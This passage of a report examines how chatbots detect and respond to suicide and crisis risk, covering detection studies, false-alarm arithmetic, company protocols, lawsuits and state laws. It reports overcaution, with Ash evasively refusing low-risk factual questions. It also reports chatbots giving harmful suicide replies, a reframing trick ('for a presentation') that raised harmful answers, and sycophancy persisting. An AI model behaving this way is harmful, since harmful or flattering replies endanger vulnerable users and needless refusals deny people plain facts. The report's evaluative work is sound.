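A better chatbot could, in principle, have avoided all 13 corrections. It couldn't have stopped participants from having suicidal thoughts, although a good enough reply might have made some of the 15 interventions unnecessary. The published totals don't show how Therabot replied in those 15 cases before staff stepped in, or what happened afterward.

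Checking every message avoids relying on an automated detector that misses cases, but it takes a lot of work. About 100 participants used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. The staff therefore intervened about once for every 900 messages. A research team can do this much checking for a hundred people, but a service with millions of users would need software to choose what the staff read. Even in the trial, participants saw a bad reply before anyone could correct it.

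After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, on the same questionnaire that Sona used. This is good evidence that the chatbot with staff supervision was better than waiting, but we can learn little from it about the supervision itself, because everyone who used Therabot had it. Researchers would have to compare different kinds of monitoring on the same chatbot to measure the effect of supervision, and few ethics boards would allow a version with none. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz said that a team running such a trial must be ready to step in, possibly at once.

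### When the detector missed and the chatbot didn't

Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, has two independent protections. The chatbot is trained to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to offer crisis resources. A classifier also checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk. The classifier doesn't process the chatbot's replies, so researchers can compare what each protection caught.

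*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half came from September 2025 and half from December. A language-model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations flagged by the judge but not by the classifier.

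| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Real cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| Missed cases in which the chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The judge flagged fewer conversations in December because the team raised the threshold from one reading in four to three in four. The lower threshold had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing.

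A chatbot that understands the conversation can detect a crisis better than software built for detection. The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. In one case, a user had told the chatbot about a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and urges to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier found nothing, but the chatbot understood it and offered help.

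This strongly supports improving the reply, but it doesn't make the classifier redundant. The psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. What the classifier added depends on how often the chatbot failed in that group and only the banner offered help. The banner added little if the chatbot nearly always responded well, but it may have been important if the chatbot sometimes continued an ordinary conversation.

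The same gap makes it hard to assess the classifier's accuracy. It caught at most 85% of the known cases in the judge's pile (456 out of 536), and fewer if some of the 456 conversations it flagged were false alarms.

The psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations, but only 1% of the conversations contained a case. Six successes out of six are still compatible with a chatbot that fails up to 46% of the people at risk. The result for the 80 missed cases is more informative, though another language model had selected those conversations.

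The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. One user mentioned it with an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. Another agreed to contact someone, but the chatbot gave no crisis number. The third calmed down during the conversation and later wrote that the urge had passed. It is sensible for a safety audit to count the chatbot's reply to the third user as a failure, but whether a reply includes the right crisis number doesn't reliably show whether it helped.

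An earlier study of Ash is less informative about crises. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 users for up to ten weeks. Classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and a clinician confirmed that the user had received crisis information in every one. The team checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 0.25%, or about 19 sessions in the whole study. The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or a psychotic disorder, for whom the safeguards matter most.

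The company behind Ash led both studies of it, and users had to opt in. Despite these limits, the studies offer more evidence than most services have published. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of trials, found no serious harm that researchers blamed directly on a chatbot, but many of the trials didn't report adverse events at all. In a student pilot, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, the software was supposed to alert therapists to harmful content, and it never did. That could mean there was no harmful content or the software missed it. Researchers can tell which only by checking conversations that didn't trigger alerts, as they did for Ash.

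### What a better reply can do alone

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash's chatbot without its classifier or banner. It gave a harmful answer to 0.4% of test questions about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% to 44% for three versions of GPT-5. Ash's rate rose to 10% when the researchers followed up by saying that the request was for a presentation. Ash was also evasive, directly answering only about 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky, such as requests for national statistics. This may frustrate someone who wants a plain fact, and a chatbot can avoid a subject without recognising that a person is in danger.

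The GPT models in that comparison didn't have the protections of the ChatGPT app, because the team reached them through an API, the connection developers use to build a model into their own products. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put the same 30 questions to five companies' models through both APIs and the companies' own apps, 100 times each. For the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the apps. A small firm that builds a mental-health chatbot on an API therefore can't assume the model comes with the app's protections, and has to add its own, either to the reply or to the monitoring around it.

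An earlier study, published in August 2025, found poor replies in many such products. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent 29 chatbots increasingly serious messages based on a standard scale of suicide risk. Twenty-four of the chatbots were for mental health and five were general-purpose models, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* explains that the researchers checked whether each chatbot responded consistently, gave the correct emergency number, advised the user to contact a professional, and clearly stated its limits.

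None of the 29 chatbots gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a phone number for another country. When a user hinted that they would go through with suicide, one chatbot praised their determination and asked about their plans.

Developers could have fixed many of these failures without inferring the user's mental state, storing a record or alerting anyone. The messages became explicit, so a competent chatbot could have recognized the crisis from them. To give the right emergency number, the app needed to know the user's country, which is far less sensitive than their mental health.

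Glasner and colleagues compare their results with this test and argue that reaching even some of the people at risk may be an improvement on existing chatbots. They may be right, but the Wroclaw team scored what chatbots wrote, while the Sona team counted how many people clinicians contacted. The 55 people who kept talking to Sona without speaking to a clinician depended on its replies, which could be better or worse than those of the 29 chatbots.

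The 2025 test is now a poor guide to the leading general-purpose models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. *Between Help and Harm* found that several of the five models it tested responded fairly reliably when people stated a crisis openly, but all five had trouble with indirect or ambiguous signs.

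A good crisis reply also needs more than a phone number. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based suicide-prevention content. However, in a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), who describe this survey in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, considered it to be at high risk of bias. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died.

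The remaining failures are harder to fix by checking whether the chatbot's reply includes a crisis message. In Transluce's simulations, most models were still too willing to help write farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, though they often suggested getting help in the same reply. A monitor that checks only for a crisis number would pass such replies, while banning the subject would also block novelists.

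## False alarms when the condition is rare

A detector can classify almost every conversation correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because very few users of a general chatbot are in crisis in any given week. This limits what a company can justify doing with a flag. Showing a helpline number to thousands of people who don't need one does little harm, but sending police to their homes would do a lot.

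### How rare the conditions are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often signs of three problems appear in ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so the rows overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the rates still hold, 0.15% of them is about 1.35 million people.

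OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when what is measured is rare. A detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of users would report a rate of 0.2% even in a week when nobody was suicidal. The company also acknowledged a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement doesn't give the precision or recall of OpenAI's own system.

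*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate from outside OpenAI, based on 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations classified by a language model. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, but 4.90% touched on mental health. The study counted conversations and used broader categories than OpenAI, so it can't confirm or correct the company's figures.

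False alarms can greatly distort such a count. Against human ratings of 370 conversations, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flagged about 5% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for the entire 4.90%. Either the classifier wrongly flagged a smaller share of unrelated conversations in the full collection than in the sample, or false alarms make up much of the higher estimate.

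### From accuracy to predictive value

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really are cases. It depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all users who are correctly flagged, and the bottom line adds those flagged by mistake.

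Glasner and colleagues tested the model that reads Sona's transcripts on a set of dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts (a sensitivity of 100%) and left alone 307 of 309 with no sign of a crisis (a specificity of 99.4%). In Sona's July group, 20.5% of participants reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm on the first questionnaire. At that prevalence, nearly every flag would be right:

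PPV = 0.205 ÷ (0.205 + 0.0065 × 0.795) ≈ 98%

With OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, the same detector would be wrong about four times out of five:

PPV = 0.0015 ÷ (0.0015 + 0.0065 × 0.9985) ≈ 19%

Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,500 people and wrongly flag about 6,500.

Even the 19% is uncertain, because it depends on two mistakes in 309 dialogues. With one mistake the answer would be 32%, and with three it would be 13%. The 95% confidence limits that Glasner and colleagues report give a wider range:

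| Assumed accuracy | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limits (sensitivity 100%, specificity 99.8%) | 1,500 | 2,000 | 43% |
| Measured (100%, 99.4%) | 1,500 | 6,500 | 19% |
| Lower limits (93.8%, 97.7%) | 1,400 | 23,000 | 6% |

For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.15% of the people who aren't at risk. To show a rate that low with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to test it on about 2,000 harmless dialogues without a false alarm.

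### Why the real figure is probably lower

The benchmark result is only a rough guide to how the detector would perform on a general chatbot. The 309 harmless dialogues contained no warning signs, because the researchers left ambiguous ones out of the comparison. Real users write about grief, past crises and fictional deaths, and a detector will make more mistakes on those conversations than on recipe requests.

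The benchmark also counts dialogues, while OpenAI's 0.15% counts users. Someone who has ten conversations in a week gives the detector ten chances to flag them wrongly. If those mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 6% of such users, and the PPV would fall to about 2%. In practice, the detector might flag the same novelist every time, so the mistakes would fall on fewer people and the PPV would drop less.

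The calculation also mixes three definitions of a case. The questionnaire includes passive thoughts of being better off dead, the benchmark's positive cases had active suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI's estimate requires explicit signs of planning or intent. A flag can therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another. For example, only one of the 71 assessments after Sona's alerts found an acute case.

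### How sure a service should be before it acts

A low PPV doesn't make a flag useless. Whether to act on it depends on how much the action helps someone who is in danger and how much it harms someone who isn't. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

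which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The values below are invented and use an arbitrary common unit.

| Action | Benefit in a true case (B) | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Clinician's phone call | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Police visit | 20 | 30 | 60% |

At a probability of 19%, the banner is easily justified and the phone call barely is. A police visit isn't justified, even though it has by far the largest benefit in a true case, because it would bring an average gain of 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 and an average loss of 0.81 × 30 = 24.3. It still isn't justified at 43%. At 6%, only the banner is justified.

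According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), ChatGPT directed users with suicidal intent to crisis lines, but OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

People can disagree about the values and often have little evidence for them. *B* is how much the action helps someone who is really at risk, not the value of a life, and none of the Sona, Therabot or Ash studies measured it. If a police visit makes a suicidal person less safe, *B* is negative, and no level of certainty that the person is at risk justifies the visit.

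There is a little evidence on *C*. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants about being contacted. One, who had only been talking about their history, was surprised by the call but found it "a little heartwarming". Another felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly. All seven had responded to a clinician, so the interviews probably missed the people who disliked the contact most.

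### What human review adds

A human reviewer acts as a second test. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true cases and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. Per million users, they would forward 1,350 of the 1,500 true flags and 650 of the 6,500 false ones. The PPV would rise from 19% to about 68%, which is high enough to justify even the police visit in the table. Starting from the lower confidence limits, it would rise only to about 36%.

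The reviewers would also dismiss 150 people who were in danger. For every million users, strangers would read the private conversations of about 8,000 people, most of whom were not in danger. With 900 million users, that would be about 7 million reviews a week, which would take around 15,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes per review.

The assumed 90% may also be too high. In McBain and colleagues' study, two reviewers judged whether conversations concerned mental health, which is easier than judging whether someone is in danger. They agreed on 94% of the conversations, but agreement was easy because most had nothing to do with mental health. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65.

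Real review teams are much smaller than 15,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the ChatGPT messages it has to review. OpenAI has said it plans to automate detection fully and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, may reach a small, vetted team. A stricter filter would reduce the workload and the number of private chats that staff read, but staff would never see the cases the filter missed.

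Glasner and colleagues propose that the app ask flagged people the clinicians' screening questions. This second test would take less staff time, because staff could reserve immediate calls for people who report current suicidal thoughts. Researchers would need to evaluate it first.

### Predicting what people will do

A detector can correctly identify suicidal thoughts without showing whether the person will act on them. Most people with such thoughts never attempt suicide, so a company that wants to prevent deaths also has to consider how well anyone can predict suicidal behaviour. Two reviews published within a month of each other reached nearly opposite conclusions on this question.

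*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health or insurance records. In studies that followed whole groups of people, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. At the average prevalence in those studies, only 6% of the people flagged for suicide died by suicide, and 17% of those flagged for self-harm needed hospital treatment for it. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about one in 1,000 people flagged by a similar model would die by suicide within a year.

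The review concludes that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. It recommends that hospitals instead assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare. It also found that study design can make a model look more accurate than it is. For self-harm, sensitivity was 82% in studies that compared selected patients with selected controls, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Chatbot benchmarks also use selected cases, so they too could overstate accuracy.

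*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 167 models and calls blanket criticism of their performance "not evidence-based". It focuses on the C index, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to someone who goes on to harm themselves than to someone who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The median in tests on new data was 0.81, similar to models doctors use for heart disease, and five models performed well overall. *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) reports a similar 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms to predict self-injury without suicidal intent.

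These results can all be true because the C index doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is. A model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rightly note that services with limited resources must choose somehow, and that the usual alternative is unaided clinical judgement. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data, and the review rated every study that developed a model as at high risk of bias.

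Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what action follows a flag. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a simple programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective with a test that caught only 17% of cases. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a test that caught 36%. Both figures assume a specificity of 95%. Spittal and colleagues object that most people who needed help would still go without it. For a chatbot, their objection is a reason to give every user careful replies and easy access to crisis numbers, and to reserve flags for help that the company can't offer to everyone.

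The threshold formula also requires a real probability, which a model's score may not be. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that one set of models overestimated the risk of suicide two- to fourfold among the patients it ranked in the top 0.5%, the people a service would be most likely to act on. Developers of about a quarter of the models had also rebalanced their data to make the rare outcome look more common, and they corrected for this in only one case.

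Chatbot classifiers can have the same problem. The DelusionScore, for example, was trained on equal numbers of delusion-related and ordinary posts. Suppose a score of 0.90 meant a 90% probability of psychosis or mania in a population where half the people had one of those conditions. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, the same evidence would give a probability of only about 0.6%.

### Errors that fall unequally

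Average accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups. One study in the review by Spittal and colleagues tested a model on patients at an American Indian health service in the southwestern United States. The model flagged 37% of the patients who went on to harm themselves and 28% of those who didn't. A flag raised a patient's estimated chance of self-harm from 1.9% to only 2.5%. At the average accuracy of the models in the review, a flag would have raised it to about 15%.

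This isn't a clean comparison between groups, because the studies also differed in their models, cut-offs and follow-up times. The review couldn't assess bias in individual algorithms. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only 6% of models and tests on new data came from outside North America, Europe and Australia.

Even if a detector had the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, its flags would be right more often in groups where the condition is more common. In Sona's April group, 27% of participants whose education ended with high school reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm, compared with 6% of those with postgraduate education. At the lower confidence limits for Sona's detector, 94% of flags would be right in the high-school group and 73% in the postgraduate group. To make flags equally reliable, a company could set a different threshold for each group, but it would then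 have to ask users about their education or infer it from their chats.

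## What general-purpose chatbots do when they detect a crisis

General-purpose chatbots usually respond to a crisis inside the conversation, with a more careful reply or a helpline number. Companies contact another person much less often, and their rules depend on whether the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have described these procedures in detail, but without figures on what happened to the users afterwards.

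The table lists the responses in order of how far they reach beyond the chat.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | What other people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The chatbot recognises distress | The chatbot | Nothing |
| Different model | Signs of distress, or an account that seems to belong to a minor | Software | Nothing |
| Helpline banner | A classifier's flag | Software | Nothing |
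| Human review | A flag for violence, or for suicide if the user has a linked parent or contact | Software | Staff read the conversation |
| Alert to a parent or contact | Reviewers find a serious concern | Staff | That there is a concern, without the transcript |
| Report to the police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Staff | The police learn about the user and the threat |

### Responses inside the chat

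Anthropic trains Claude to respond to suicidal users with care and to point them to helplines, professionals or people they trust. Its late-2025 models replied appropriately to about 99% of single test messages that showed a clear risk. Longer conversations were harder, and Claude Opus 4.5 handled 86% of them appropriately, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

Anthropic also tested whether a model can recover from bad replies, as Mehta and colleagues recommend. It had newer Claude models continue, from the middle, real conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

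In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations. Many may not have needed correcting, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. But Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back more, corrected course in 37%, so Opus probably let some flattery continue. Chatbots seem to change their replies more reliably when a user is openly in crisis than when they have spent an hour encouraging the user's belief.

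OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and automatically blocks those that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. The company acknowledged in August 2025 that it had failed to block some of these replies because the classifiers underestimated their severity.

Another option is to switch models. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations from other ChatGPT models to safer ones. Other companies mostly adapt the chatbot to the user's age. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes several examples. Character.AI, a companion app, runs minors' accounts on a more conservative model and banned open-ended chats for them in 2025. Google prevents its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors, and Meta says it designs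 its AI characters not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways.

A user's age is less sensitive information than their mental health, and a company can restrict a minor's account without inferring anything about the user's condition. But age-based protections don't help an adult in crisis. JCOTS also points out that companies reveal little about how well their voluntary safeguards work.

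### Anthropic's banner

A separate classifier, not Claude itself, triggers the helpline banner in Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic's published protocol lists three triggers: possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, requests for advice on helping someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Because such fiction triggers the banner too, the classifier doesn't have to determine whether a novelist is writing about themselves.

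The banner offers helplines for the user's location, chosen by ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. This should prevent it from giving phone numbers for the wrong country, a problem the Wroclaw researchers found in other chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may also link to a short safety plan that users can fill in anonymously with Koko, a nonprofit. Dismissing the banner doesn't affect a user's account, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the chat.

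Anthropic would rather show the banner to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. The banner's weakness is that once it appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. If a user's story about a character triggers the banner and the user makes a statement about themselves half an hour later, the help has to come from Claude's reply.

None of these three documents reports how many people see the banner, how many use it, or whether it helps. Anthropic could count clicks without reading any more of a conversation, although a click wouldn't show whether anyone answered the phone.

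### Who reads the conversation

OpenAI has human reviewers assess possible threats to other people. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and other tools to find these threats. Reviewers then read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban.

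OpenAI handles suicidal messages differently. If an adult hasn't nominated a contact, the responses OpenAI describes all stay in the chat: a supportive reply, local crisis numbers and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. This protects the user's privacy and avoids the millions of weekly reviews that even an accurate detector could generate, but it also means that a person can be in serious danger without anyone at the company knowing.

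### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI introduced alerts for the parents of teenagers in autumn 2025. The parent and teenager link their accounts, but the parent can't read the teenager's chats. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. Meta has announced a more routine disclosure, in which parents can see the topics their teenagers discuss with its chatbots.

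Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, extends alerts to adults:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
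4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message.

The message includes the user's name, the general reason for concern and a request that the contact check in, but no details or transcripts from the chat. The sample in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI promises on the same help page that reviewers won't receive a conversation unless ChatGPT has notified the user. The May announcement covered self-harm in general, whereas the help page refers only to suicide.

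The notice to the user might help by itself, since a person who reads it and phones their sister already has the help the alert was meant to bring. Even if the alert arrives an hour later, a friend may be more likely to get an answer than Sona's clinicians, who were strangers to the people they phoned.

However, a friend isn't a clinician. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, listen, and help the person find more support. If they can't reach the person, they should try another way, consider asking someone else to check, and call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. OpenAI's privacy rule means they have to judge the danger without knowing what the user wrote, so a frightened relative may request a police visit that the full conversation would have shown to be unnecessary.

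OpenAI's announcement and help pages don't report how many people have enrolled in Trusted Contact, how many alerts the company has sent, or how many of those alerts were correct. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the feature works better than a helpline number.

### Reports to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was not referring cases of self-harm. By April 2026, it said more firmly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The user doesn't have to mention a target, a weapon or a time, because OpenAI believes someone may be dangerous without discussing those details with ChatGPT.

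Flexible criteria should catch more real threats, but they also make it easier to report someone who is only angry or writing a thriller.

The police can also approach the company. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "to a person". That person could be the user, so OpenAI's restraint about reporting self-harm may limit what it volunteers to the police more than what it gives them on request. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but this figure doesn't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

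Under Anthropic's protocol, staff assess how specific and imminent the suicide risk is when a user or someone else reports a concern about a person's safety. The protocol doesn't list the actions staff can take.

### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded his age and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". The family alleges that the systems never stopped a conversation.

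OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to ThePrint, the company said in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. If so, the software recognised many of the messages, and the chatbot often gave the standard response. There seems to have been no next step for when that response kept failing. Even a rule that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 chances to bring in a human reviewer. The scores alone can't show that a reviewer would have helped, but someone who had already seen a helpline number dozens of times probably needed something else.

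Detection may have failed too. The family alleges that an image he uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had discussed suicide with the chatbot for months. A human reviewer who saw only high-scoring items would not have seen it.

The case is also a strong argument for fixing the AI first. In their complaint, Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and gave him harmful guidance. If that is true, better replies would have mattered more than a better alert. The family also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model he used. The model successfully handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

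OpenAI didn't yet alert parents when Adam died. In a similar case today, it might alert a parent, but only if the family had linked their accounts and a reviewer agreed that the signs were serious.

The allegations remain unproven. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case with other lawsuits over ChatGPT so one judge can manage them together. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the group had about two dozen cases in July 2026, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

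### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* (Urquhart, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had identified an account connected with her in June 2025 and later banned it for violating its usage policy. The company had not told the police about the account.

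What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Other plaintiffs say the company's global affairs team blocked the recommendation, and OpenAI denies their claims, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities.

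Unlike in the Raine case, OpenAI acted on what it found, by banning the account. But a ban is a response to misuse of a product. It takes ChatGPT away from someone who might use it to plan an attack, but it also means the company can no longer monitor that account and ChatGPT can no longer reply in a way that might calm them. The person may still be dangerous. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI first identified the account.

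To judge whether OpenAI's rule was reasonable in June 2025, one would need to know how many similar accounts the company had found and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, even though reporting this account to the police looks like the obvious choice in hindsight. If trained staff read these conversations and recommended a report, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI had much stronger evidence than an automated flag. The argument would then be about who should have the authority to reject such a recommendation, and on what grounds.

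It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. In early September 2026, OpenAI asked the US court to send the lawsuits to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could give evidence about the cause are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The province sued later that month, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

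### Laws that require detection

Several American states now require companies to detect crises. In 2025, New York passed the first law specifically about chatbots. It requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California followed with SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and referring users at risk to crisis services.

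By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Many bills follow California's model, with a crisis protocol, helpline referrals, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and safety reports. Congress hadn't passed a federal law by then, though the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to provide crisis resources to minors.

Some of these laws may not cover the most widely used chatbots, because they apply to companion chatbots and contain long lists of exemptions. JCOTS also warns that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague and that states have no technical agency to clarify them.

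California's law also requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to publish their detectors' sensitivity or false alarm rate, or what happened to the people they referred.

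A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. It rises if more users are in crisis, if the detector wrongly flags more users, or if the chatbot repeats the same hotline number to someone it isn't helping. ChatGPT allegedly directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which could look like diligence in a report that only counts referrals. JCOTS suggests that Virginia should also collect the circumstances of referrals and the cases in which a chatbot responded badly to a crisis. This information would be more useful than the count.

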